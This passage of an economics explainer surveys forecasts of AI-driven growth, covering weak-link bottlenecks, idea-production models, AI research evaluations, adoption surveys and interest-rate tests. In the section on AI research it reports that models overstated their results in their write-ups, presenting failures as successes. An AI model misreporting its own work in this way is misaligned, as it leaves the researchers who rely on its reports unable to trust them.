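People who expect faster growth can accept a low elasticity and still reject Jones's dates. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post Bayesian Investor wrote after one of Jones's talks, mainly argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer one of the weak links. Growth then depends on how cheaply the economy can build more machine workers.

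Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation extends a past pattern in which machines took over one kind of task at a time. Bayesian Investor replies that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they learned from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from this change. A system that can learn most jobs could simultaneously automate many of the tasks that hold back growth.

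This is a good reason not to assume that office work will be automated at the old rate, but it is a weaker reason for physical work. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably still do for several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of these tasks matter for growth. The prediction depends on robots matching a typical person at general labour by then, and on the remaining obstacles being mostly ordinary hardware engineering.

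On these assumptions, Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, with energy and other physical limits replacing labour as the main constraints. But robots that can do most jobs would still have to be built in large numbers. If the world had a million such robots in 2030 and doubled the number every year, it would have about 100 million by late 2036, fewer than the number of workers in the United States.

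The history of driverless cars also suggests a longer wait. Jones notes that they are still in development more than 20 years after the American defence research agency DARPA held a race for them in 2005. Erdil also allows more time, with a median date of 2040 for full automation.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode even while some weak links remain, if automation advances fast enough. Jones agrees that the feedback from automation eventually dominates if weak links keep disappearing, so he and his critics disagree mostly about when that will happen.

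### Acemoglu's hard tasks and the current evidence

Acemoglu divides tasks into easy ones and hard ones. The hard tasks have no clear measure of success and include office work such as hiring the right candidate. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) contrasts this division with Korinek's view that difficulty is continuous and that AI will gradually take on harder tasks as developers train larger models.

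The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent's work was at least as good as the human professional's on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

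Many such projects have no single right answer, so they share at least one feature of Acemoglu's hard tasks. A rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in 13 months is hard to reconcile with a lasting barrier and fits Korinek's view better. But freelance projects suit AI better than most jobs do. The hard part of an ordinary office job is often working out what needs to be done, and a freelance client has already done that by separating the work from the rest of the business and writing down what they want.

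Epoch AI's tests are closer to an ordinary job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) describes how Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

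The failures look much like what Acemoglu describes. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had difficulty picking out the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, so they are poor at judging when a task is finished. Acemoglu's distinction still describes current models fairly well, though the Remote Labor Index suggests that the boundary is moving quickly.

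Acemoglu's growth forecast depends far less on this distinction than on his assumption that AI will affect only 4.6 percent of the economy, which now looks much too low. If AI could complete 41 percent of all cognitive work as well as a professional, it could do about a quarter of the economy's work. With his average cost saving of 14.4 percent, total factor productivity would rise by 3.7 percent. If AI saved all the labour in those tasks at negligible cost, productivity would rise by nearly 14 percent.

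Neither figure can serve as a forecast, because freelance projects are too unusual a sample and businesses would also have to put AI to use. The two figures differ because of how much human time AI saves, which depends heavily on how hard its work is to check. If a professional can find and fix the faults in an AI's report within an hour, AI has saved most of a day's work, even if the report falls short of Epoch's standard, but it has saved almost nothing if the professional has to redo the analysis to find them.

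## Whether AI speeds up research enough to keep growth rising

When AI takes over existing work, it raises output, but this growth ends once AI does everything it can at the lowest cost it can reach. After that, growth stays high only if new ideas keep making people and machines more productive. Forecasters who expect explosive growth usually expect AI to find many of those ideas.

### Research effort and the stock of ideas

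Because everyone can use an idea at once, one discovery can raise the output of every worker. Economists describe the supply of discoveries with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995, building on work by Paul Romer:

growth rate of A = ν × R^λ ÷ A^b

- A now stands for the stock of ideas. Economists measure it by its effect, so 1 percent more ideas eventually means 1 percent more output per worker.
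- R is research effort: the people, equipment and computing that go into research.
- λ shows how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, twice the effort yields twice as many discoveries. It is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work.
- b shows how quickly ideas become harder to find. When A rises by 1 percent, the same effort produces about b percent less growth. Economists usually write b as 1 − φ.
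- ν is a constant that fits the equation to the data.

In their model for Anthropic, Korinek and colleagues set λ to 1 and b to 2.86, using estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They assume that ideas would grow by 1.67 percent a year without AI. To sustain that rate, research spending would have to grow by 2.86 × 1.67, or 4.8 percent a year.

Suppose research spending doubles overnight and then goes on growing by 4.8 percent a year.

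| Years after the doubling | Growth of ideas per year | Ideas compared with no doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.34% | the same |
| 10 | 2.42% | +12% |
| 20 | 2.07% | +18% |
| 50 | 1.75% | +25% |
| Eventually | 1.67% | +27% |

Doubling the research budget doubles the growth of ideas at first, but the extra discoveries use up the easier ideas. Once the stock of ideas is 27 percent larger, each further percent of growth takes twice as much effort, because 1.27^2.86 is about 2. The doubled budget then only maintains the old growth rate. If ideas never became harder to find (b = 0), doubling the budget would permanently double the growth of ideas.

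### When AI researchers multiply

A country can add AI researchers as soon as it can pay for the chips, but it can't quickly add human ones. With AI researchers, research effort therefore rises with output, which restores the feedback loop between ideas and output that Davidson described.

Whether growth keeps accelerating depends on the strength of this loop. Suppose a 1 percent increase in the stock of ideas eventually raises output by x percent, and a 1 percent increase in output, and with it research spending, eventually raises the stock of ideas by y percent. With b at 2.86, y is 1/2.86, or about 0.35.

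While people do most of the production, x is about 1. A 1 percent gain in ideas leads to a further gain of 0.35 percent, then 0.12 percent, and so on. These gains add up to about 1.5 percent. The loop therefore makes the level effect larger, but growth still returns to its old rate.

If machines also do much of the production, the extra output pays for more machine workers, which produce still more output, so x rises. If x reached 3, each round of gains would be 5 percent larger than the one before, and growth would keep accelerating.

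Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, derived the condition for an economy in which the elasticity of substitution across tasks is one:

[s ÷ (1 − α)] × [β ÷ (1 − φ)] > 1

The brackets correspond to x and y. α is the share of production tasks that machines do, β is the share of research tasks they do, and s is the percentage by which 1 percent more ideas raises output before any new investment. In the paper's example, α, β and φ are all one half, and growth explodes if s is above one half.

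That example assumes that ideas become harder to find much more slowly than Korinek and colleagues estimate. With their b of 2.86 and s at 0.6, automating half of each kind of task gives 1.2 × 0.17, or about 0.2, far below the threshold. If machines did all research, they would also have to do about 79 percent of production to reach the threshold.

Jones has since noted an error in the published proof of this result, but the result still holds. Philip Trammell supplied a correct proof, and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro later found another, which Jones calls elegant.

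The chapter covers several other cases:

| What machines do | What ever-faster growth requires |
|---|---|
| All production | Ideas keep improving |
| All research, while people produce the goods | b below 1 |
| Part of both, elasticity of one | x × y above 1 |
| A fixed part of both, elasticity below one | Impossible |

Korinek and colleagues' estimate of b is far from meeting the condition in the second row. If it is right, even fully automating research would not by itself make growth explode.

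Even when a condition is met, growth may stay slow for decades. Suppose b is 0.5, research effort rises in step with ideas, and growth starts at 2 percent a year. Under the equation, growth takes 50 years to reach 4 percent, and output becomes infinite after 100 years.

Growth can also rise without exploding. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year, human researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If this raises the annual growth rate of effective research effort by 3 percentage points, the growth rate of ideas eventually rises by about 1 point (3 ÷ 2.86) and stays higher for as long as the process continues.

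### The faster loop in software

A single value of b for the whole economy may hide large differences between fields. Software matters most because AI researchers are software. If an improvement halves the computing power an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. As long as ideas for better software don't become harder to find too quickly, each doubling in the number of AI researchers comes sooner than the last, even with no new chips.

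*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in each research field makes research in the others more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes in the model if the two loops together are strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

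In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth became infinite within six years when software research was fully automated, even though only 5 percent of research tasks in other fields were. The finding that fast enough automation can overcome bottlenecks doesn't contradict Aghion, Jones and Jones, who ruled out an explosion for an elasticity below one only if people keep doing some fixed part of the work.

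The simulation is simple, as its developers acknowledge, and its six years begin with an event that has not yet happened. If AI did 90 percent of software research and people did the rest, the human work could still limit how fast the research went. The result therefore depends on whether AI can take over whole research projects, including choosing what to study.

### Why research adds under 1 percent by 2030 in Anthropic's model

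In Anthropic's model, AI-driven research raises the stock of ideas by 0.07 percent by 2030 in the modest scenario and by 0.20 percent in the substantial one, even less than the 0.6 percent mentioned earlier for the extreme scenario.

The model assumes that research spending is a given share of GDP, so AI increases research effort by the same percentage as GDP. In the extreme scenario, both are 32 percent higher by 2030. This raises the growth of ideas only from 1.67 to 2.02 percent a year. Nearly all the extra GDP arrives after 2027, which leaves little time for discoveries to accumulate. If research effort stayed 32 percent higher for good, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10 percent larger.

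Discoveries in the model never let AI do new tasks, which is why Korinek and colleagues call the result a likely lower bound. If AI designed a much better AI in 2028, the model could include the benefit only through its assumptions about AI's abilities, which are chosen in advance. They say the productivity gains they assume already include any gains from AI improving itself, so adding a separate estimate of those gains to the extreme scenario could count them twice.

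The model may also understate how much AI speeds up other research, since AI laboratories and software firms use AI far more than the average business. In the same equation, doubling all research effort in the economy in mid-2026 would make the stock of ideas about 5 percent larger by the start of 2030, and a tenfold increase would make it about 36 percent larger. The small result therefore depends on AI increasing research effort gradually and by a third at most.

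### AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026

Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI can make important discoveries. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof uses a completely new construction.

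Later that month, Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in computer science. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. In November, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

These results strongly suggest that AI can do more than rearrange what people already know. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a formal proof and no one has to run an experiment. An AI system can try thousands of approaches and quickly discard the failures. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample, which AI had helped to find, was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute force.

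### AI's record in AI research

AI has also taken over much of the engineering in AI research. Jack Clark argued in *Automating AI Research* (Import AI, May 2026) that AI systems could already automate a major component of the work. Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9 percent on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, which is about as high as the test can measure. Clark wrote that most people he met at leading laboratories now coded entirely through AI.

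According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. Anthropic said in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about research direction. But it also said no AI had yet designed its own successor without human help. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the independent evaluator METR, reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

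*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether models could invent something new. The models had to find an improvement that worked as well as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent training method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. They had never seen the method, and they could spend thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.

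One training method is a small sample, and inventing a method as good as a published success is a demanding standard. Most human researchers would probably also fail if they had only one attempt. But human researchers don't usually report a failure as a success, and AI saves a laboratory less time if the laboratory has to check every claim.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents more freedom. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of AI usage, additional computing for experiments and web access. Those researchers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

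The agents completed all the engineering without help, and their early ideas closely resembled those of the human researchers. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats to their papers. They finished with hours and more than half of their AI budget left. Their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

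The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Conference reviewing is also unreliable. In NeurIPS's experiments, a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. But this unreliability mostly affects borderline papers, and the AI's papers were far from the borderline. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

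Anthropic's figure on research decisions is also less impressive than it sounds, because the agents have trouble choosing a direction. An AI may make hundreds of small decisions well during a project, but a single decision to abandon a dead end can matter more than all of them.

Newer models may already do better. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models averaged 65 percent on tasks from Epoch's own work. Three weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82 percent. Neither score measures original research, though some of the tasks involve planning it.

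AI can also speed up research a great deal without doing all of it. If engineering takes two thirds of the time on a project and AI makes it instant, researchers can finish three times as many projects. But if people still have to choose the questions and judge the results, further improvements in AI's engineering add nothing. The evidence from 2026 fits this large but partial speed-up better than the fully automated software research in Davidson and colleagues' simulation.

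### Research that needs experiments

Most of the economy depends on research whose results computers can't check by themselves. A new battery has to survive years of charging, and a new crop has to grow. Suppose a drug takes two years to design and eight years to test in patients. If AI designs it in a day, the total time only falls from ten years to about eight.

According to Benjamin Jones (2025), how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks AI does, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. All three favour mathematics and software over medicine or materials.

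Aghion, Jones and Jones considered what would happen if an AI improved its own intelligence without limit. Output would still depend on physical tasks, so output would explode only if the AI could also make those tasks vastly more productive. Natural laws may prevent that. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits how efficient they can get.

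A more intelligent researcher may also run out of good ideas to find. People take longer and longer to learn what others have already discovered, and AI could remove that obstacle because it can absorb far more knowledge than a person. In the authors' fishing metaphor, AI may solve a problem with the fishermen, but "it would not change what is in the pond". If the remaining discoveries are rarer or harder to reach, AI will face the same difficulty as people.

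People who expect faster growth can reply that AI would choose better experiments, replace some of them with simulations and eventually run laboratories with robots. Even a partial speed-up would be valuable. Suppose AI did half of the research tasks in every field at no cost, and human researchers moved to the other half. By the earlier formula for free tasks, research effort would double if there were no substitution between tasks and quadruple if the elasticity of substitution were 0.5. With b at 2.86, the stock of ideas would eventually be 27 percent larger in the first case and 62 percent larger in the second. In the second case, ideas would grow on average a little under 1 percentage point a year faster over the first fifty years, with most of the gain in the early decades.

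## How fast AI is adopted and what the economic data show so far

Better models and new discoveries raise output only when businesses use them, so forecasters who agree about what AI can do may still disagree by decades about when the gains will arrive. So far, firms have adopted AI faster than they did earlier technologies, but most use it lightly, and American productivity statistics show no clear effect.

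### Why earlier technologies took decades

Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors drove only about 5 percent of the machinery in American factories. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power around the building. The big gains came once firms gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work. The new layout often required a new building, which owners put off while the old one still made money. Electric motors drove about half of factory machinery by 1920, and productivity grew quickly over the next decade.

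Computers took less time. IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Growth picked up in the mid-1990s. The economist Diane Coyle writes in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) that broadband added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s, taking it to around 5 percent a year. Few Americans had broadband before 2000, so the increase probably came from computers and the internet in general.

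AI Frontiers puts the lag at 40 years for electrification and 20 for computers, while Goldman puts it at 20 years for both. The length depends on which event the lag is counted from. For AI, a 20-year lag would end in 2042 if counted from the release of ChatGPT, or in 2032 if counted from 2012, when a neural network first won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin.

AI faces similar obstacles. A hospital that wants software to read its scans may need a regulator to approve it as a medical device, an insurer to pay for it, and a court or legislature to settle who is liable when it misses a tumour. The hospital must also connect the software to its records and change what its staff do. While a firm reorganises, it pays staff to retrain and to rebuild its systems. Economic statistics include their hours but little of what they build, so measured productivity can fall before it rises.

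### How many firms use AI

Surveys give very different answers, mainly because they ask different firms different questions.

| Measure | Period | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US employer businesses, any business function | 21 September–4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Same survey, firms with 250 or more employees | Average of six surveys to 4 October 2026 | 40.7% |
| Same survey, weighted by employment | November 2025–January 2026 | 32% |
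| US businesses paying for AI, from payments data | September 2026 | More than 50% |
| Firms in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia | Published February 2026 | 69% |

The first three figures come from the US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reproduces the national series, Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence* (2026) breaks it down by firm size, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives the figure weighted by employment. The payments figure comes from Ramp, which handles corporate spending, as FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) explains. This figure misses free tools and AI built into other software, and Ramp's customers may not be typical.

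The Census series also has two breaks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 3.7 percent of businesses said in September 2023 that they used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10 percent did by late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about use in any business function, and the share jumped. In October 2026, following an executive order, it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence". The share was 24.2 percent in the first survey with the new wording and 25.0 percent in the next, so the change seems to have made little difference.

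Between the two changes, the share of American businesses using AI rose from 17.3 to 24.6 percent in 46 weeks. If it kept rising at that pace, it would reach half by the end of 2029, seven years after ChatGPT's release. Goldman's economists saw earlier boosts begin at that level of adoption, so on this measure AI is well ahead of their twenty-year pattern.

But most of this use is shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 percent of businesses using AI use it in three or fewer functions, most often sales. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives for *Firm Data on AI*. More than two thirds used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. If every hour with AI saved another hour of work, that would free less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week.

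### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

Unlike electricity, which could not help redesign factories, AI can do some of the work of its own adoption. AI Frontiers suggests that AI could automate compliance and speed up regulatory approvals. AI also runs on computers and networks that firms already have. An agent that can use ordinary office software may require even less reorganisation, because it could take over a job without the firm redesigning the job first.

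We have good evidence that AI is spreading quickly, but little evidence that AI itself is speeding up its adoption. If AI were removing obstacles faster than managers expected, adoption should exceed their plans. The Federal Reserve (2026) reported that about 9 percent of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that actual use had matched that share by the end of June. In the winter of 2025–26, firms' answers implied that 22 percent would be using AI within six months. By July, between 21 and 22 percent were.

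Adoption in health care is more encouraging. AI Frontiers recommends watching whether AI spreads into regulated, labour-intensive industries. By early October 2026, 27.6 percent of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, slightly more than the national figure. But a clinic can use AI to draft letters or send bills without anyone's approval, so the figure doesn't show that regulators have become faster. Nursing and residential care facilities, where more of the work is physical, used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

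### Productivity and employment so far

American labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures vary a lot. Over the year to that quarter, productivity rose 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. CME Group lists growth of 2.0 percent in 2023, 3.0 percent in 2024 and 2.2 percent in 2025, before later revisions.

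These rates are higher than the roughly 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates the improvement to the beginning of 2023 and puts average growth from then to the third quarter of 2025 at 2.7 percent a year. AI can't explain the start of that improvement, because hardly any firms were using it in early 2023. Growth also didn't speed up over the past year, even though the share of firms using AI rose by more than seven percentage points.

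It would be surprising if AI's effect were already visible. Korinek and colleagues' mid-2026 figures, 1.4 percent of all work done with AI and a gain of 35 to 57 percent on that work, imply that AI has raised TFP by

0.6 × 0.014 × 0.30 to 0.45 = 0.0025 to 0.0038

or about 0.1 points a year since ChatGPT's release. Statisticians often revise annual productivity growth by more than that. In March 2026, for example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of average growth over the current business cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year, largely because it had revised hours worked.

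Firms report much the same. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or just under half a percentage point a year, which is almost exactly Cowen's guess. Their forecasts may be too low for the whole economy even if they are right about their own firms, because they can't easily foresee gains from firms that don't exist yet.

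In the Census survey for the winter of 2025–26, 95.7 percent of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. The rest were split almost evenly between increases and cuts. AI may still have affected particular groups of workers. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and others that found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall, but it was not strongly linked to whether employers had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

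### Growth from building data centres

Companies' heavy spending on data centres also raises GDP, even before anyone uses the AI. This growth differs from the productivity gains in the forecasts. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips, American GDP is $4 billion higher that year. If it spends the same amount the next year, GDP is again $4 billion higher than it would be without the project, but the spending adds nothing to growth because it hasn't increased.

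EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports an estimate that a retreat in AI investment could reduce U.S. growth by about 0.3 percentage points. Economies that supply the equipment, such as Taiwan and South Korea, would probably suffer more. The 0.3 points is about four times what Acemoglu expects AI to add to annual productivity growth, so the effect of an investment boom could easily be mistaken for the productivity gains that forecasters predict.

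Capital Economics expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and to fall in 2028. Falling investment would lower GDP growth at a time when wider use of AI may be raising it, so total GDP growth could understate how much AI is improving productivity.

### What interest rates should show

Investors who expected explosive growth would have a reason to act now. If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. Lenders can then demand higher interest. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this to test what financial markets expect. The simplest version of their formula is

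r = ρ + g ÷ e

where r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, ρ measures people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and e measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. With ρ at 1 percent and e at one, consumption growth of 1 percent a year gives a real rate of 2 percent, while growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. Fear of human extinction would also raise the rate, since nobody would need savings afterwards.

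In data for the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher long-term real interest rates tended to come before faster growth. Real rates for 30 to 50 years ahead were low in January 2023, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly underestimating it.

Rates are higher today. The ten-year real yield on US government bonds was 2.91 percent on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The nominal 30-year yield was 5.295 percent, up 0.62 percentage points from a year earlier, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). Subtracting the 2.2 percent inflation implied by ten-year bonds gives a 30-year real rate of roughly 3.1 percent.

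AI is only one possible cause of the increase in real interest rates. *Is It Real?* (Chinn 2026) shows that the rise in ten-year yields since late February came mostly from real rates, not expected inflation. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) points to big jumps in real rates after the "Liberation Day" tariff announcement and the start of the war between the United States and Iran.

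The test is also poor at detecting expectations that investors hold with little confidence. Suppose consumption will grow either by 2 percent a year for ten years, or by 2 percent a year for five years and then 30 percent a year for the next five. With the same values of ρ and e, the ten-year real rate depends on the probability investors assign to the second path.

| Chance of explosive growth after five years | Ten-year real rate |
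|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 7.6% |
| 100% | 16.3% |

A 10 percent chance of explosive growth adds less than one percentage point to interest rates, because people value a bond's payout most if they end up poorer. Today's rate of 2.91 percent is therefore hard to reconcile with a widespread, confident belief in explosive growth by the early 2030s. It is compatible with investors thinking such growth is possible but unlikely, since wars and government borrowing can easily move rates by a point.

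### Why the interest-rate test is disputed

The formula leaves out risk. Chow and colleagues show that uncertainty about future growth lowers the interest rate, because people save more to protect themselves. They also give two cases where faster growth would not raise the rate. If people care only about how much they consume compared with others, growth that lifts everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. If AI creates desirable new products, people may still value extra money highly after they become rich. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that economic growth can take different forms.

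Another objection is that the people who buy safe bonds may not be the people AI makes rich. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) gives the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, who modeled an economy in which AI automates most labour and households differ. In the model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. If the gains go mainly to shareholders, people who fear for their wages may want more safe savings even as the economy booms.

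Bond yields have moved in the opposite direction from the one the simple formula predicts. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 major AI model releases from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

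In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Thirty such releases would then have lowered it by about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe because that is most of the growth rich countries normally have. The model also allows another explanation, that each release lowered investors' estimate of the chance of an extreme outcome, such as a disaster or an end to scarcity. Andrews and Farboodi list several alternatives, including Maresca's. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* favours the view that good news about AI improves the government's finances and makes its debt safer.

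The results suggest that investors pay attention to AI's progress, but they don't indicate how much growth investors expect from it. Low interest rates are modest evidence against imminent explosive growth, but they provide almost no evidence about whether AI will raise growth by half a percentage point or by two.

### What GDP leaves out

GDP largely misses the value of free services because it measures what people pay for. If 100 million Americans used a free chatbot that each would have paid $20 a month to keep, they would gain $24 billion a year. That is about 0.08 percent of GDP, slightly more than Acemoglu expects AI to add to productivity in a year, but almost none of it would appear as output. GDP can fall if free advice replaces a paid medical appointment, even when the patient is better off.

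Statisticians also struggle to measure quality. Coyle cites William Nordhaus's history of lighting, in which people had to work about three hours to buy an hour of comfortable reading light in the mid-19th century, but less than half a second by the late 20th, a fall of more than 20,000-fold. Nordhaus found that official price indexes missed most of this improvement, so official output figures missed it too. A better AI doctor or tutor at an unchanged price could pose the same problem. GDP also excludes free time, so if AI lets people finish work early, GDP may not change.

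Because of these omissions, an estimate based on output will probably understate what people lose when better AI arrives late. The understatement could be large relative to forecasts of small gains, since even modest free benefits are comparable in size to those gains. However, GDP has always missed some benefits of new technology, and nobody knows whether it misses a larger share of AI's. As Acemoglu points out, GDP also counts some harmful services as output, which pushes the estimate toward overstating the loss.

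### What would favour each group of forecasts

| Observation | AI adds under 1 point | AI adds 1 to 5 points | Explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity growth over several years | Stays near 2% | Holds at 3% or more | Passes 5% and keeps rising |
| Use within firms | Stays limited to a few functions | Spreads slowly into core work | AI runs whole operations |
| Regulated and physical work | Adoption levels off | Adoption continues with long delays | Robots and AI take over quickly |
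| Research | Progress per dollar keeps falling | Improves in some fields | Grows with computing power, not staff |
| Long-term real interest rates | Little change | Perhaps a few points higher | Probably far higher, though disputed |

Wage data would also help show which forecast is right. AI Frontiers argues that if pay falls for copywriters but holds up for nurses, teachers and tradespeople, Acemoglu is right that AI handles only easy tasks. If pay gaps between occupations narrow faster than retraining could explain, AI is moving into harder tasks. In May 2026 AI Frontiers judged that the evidence favoured the sceptics, though not decisively, partly because Census data showed adoption below 10 percent in most sectors. The national adoption rate is now about 25 percent, which counts against the sceptics, but wage and productivity data do not yet count against them as strongly.

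Larger effects of AI on productivity growth can be detected sooner. Suppose productivity growth varies by about one percentage point from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. An average over n years then has a margin of error (two standard errors) of about 2/√n points. A boost of 2 points would take one year to detect, a boost of half a point 16 years, and Acemoglu's 0.07 points more than 800 years. Forecasts of explosive growth in the near future can be tested earliest. GATE's standard settings give world growth of 23 percent for 2027, which can soon be checked, and MacAskill's bet with Moll runs only to the end of 2033.

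## Which gains a pause would postpone

A growth forecast compares an economy that gets AI's gains with one that never does. Under a pause, better models would still arrive, but later, so the economy would match neither case.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Toby Ord values a change of course by the area between the old path and the new one. For output, that area is the yearly shortfall caused by the pause, summed over every year the shortfall lasts. Its size depends on how much growth comes from models that don't exist yet, how long the pause delays them, and whether output ever returns to its old path.

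### Growth from existing models

Guthmann (2026) asked in the forum post *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* how much economic benefit and AI capability would be lost per year of a pause. Guthmann imagined that anyone could download a model as capable as Anthropic's Fable or OpenAI's Astra, while developers stopped training stronger ones. The left column of the table lists what Guthmann thought could continue, and the right column gives an example of each.

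| What could continue | Example |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a small scale | A hospital's model learns to write discharge letters the way its doctors do |
| Better harnesses, the software that gives a model tools and memory | A model that only drafted replies to customers can also look up the order and issue a refund |
| Better APIs, through which other programs use a model | Accounting software sends each invoice to the model automatically |
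| New workflows and company structures | An insurer lets AI settle small claims and moves its staff to disputed ones |
| Caching and better use of data centres | The same chips answer more questions, so each answer costs less |

Guthmann suggested that each team might use up to a hundredth of the original training compute per year for fine-tuning. A hundred teams at that limit would together use as much compute each year as the original training did, which would allow many specialised models.

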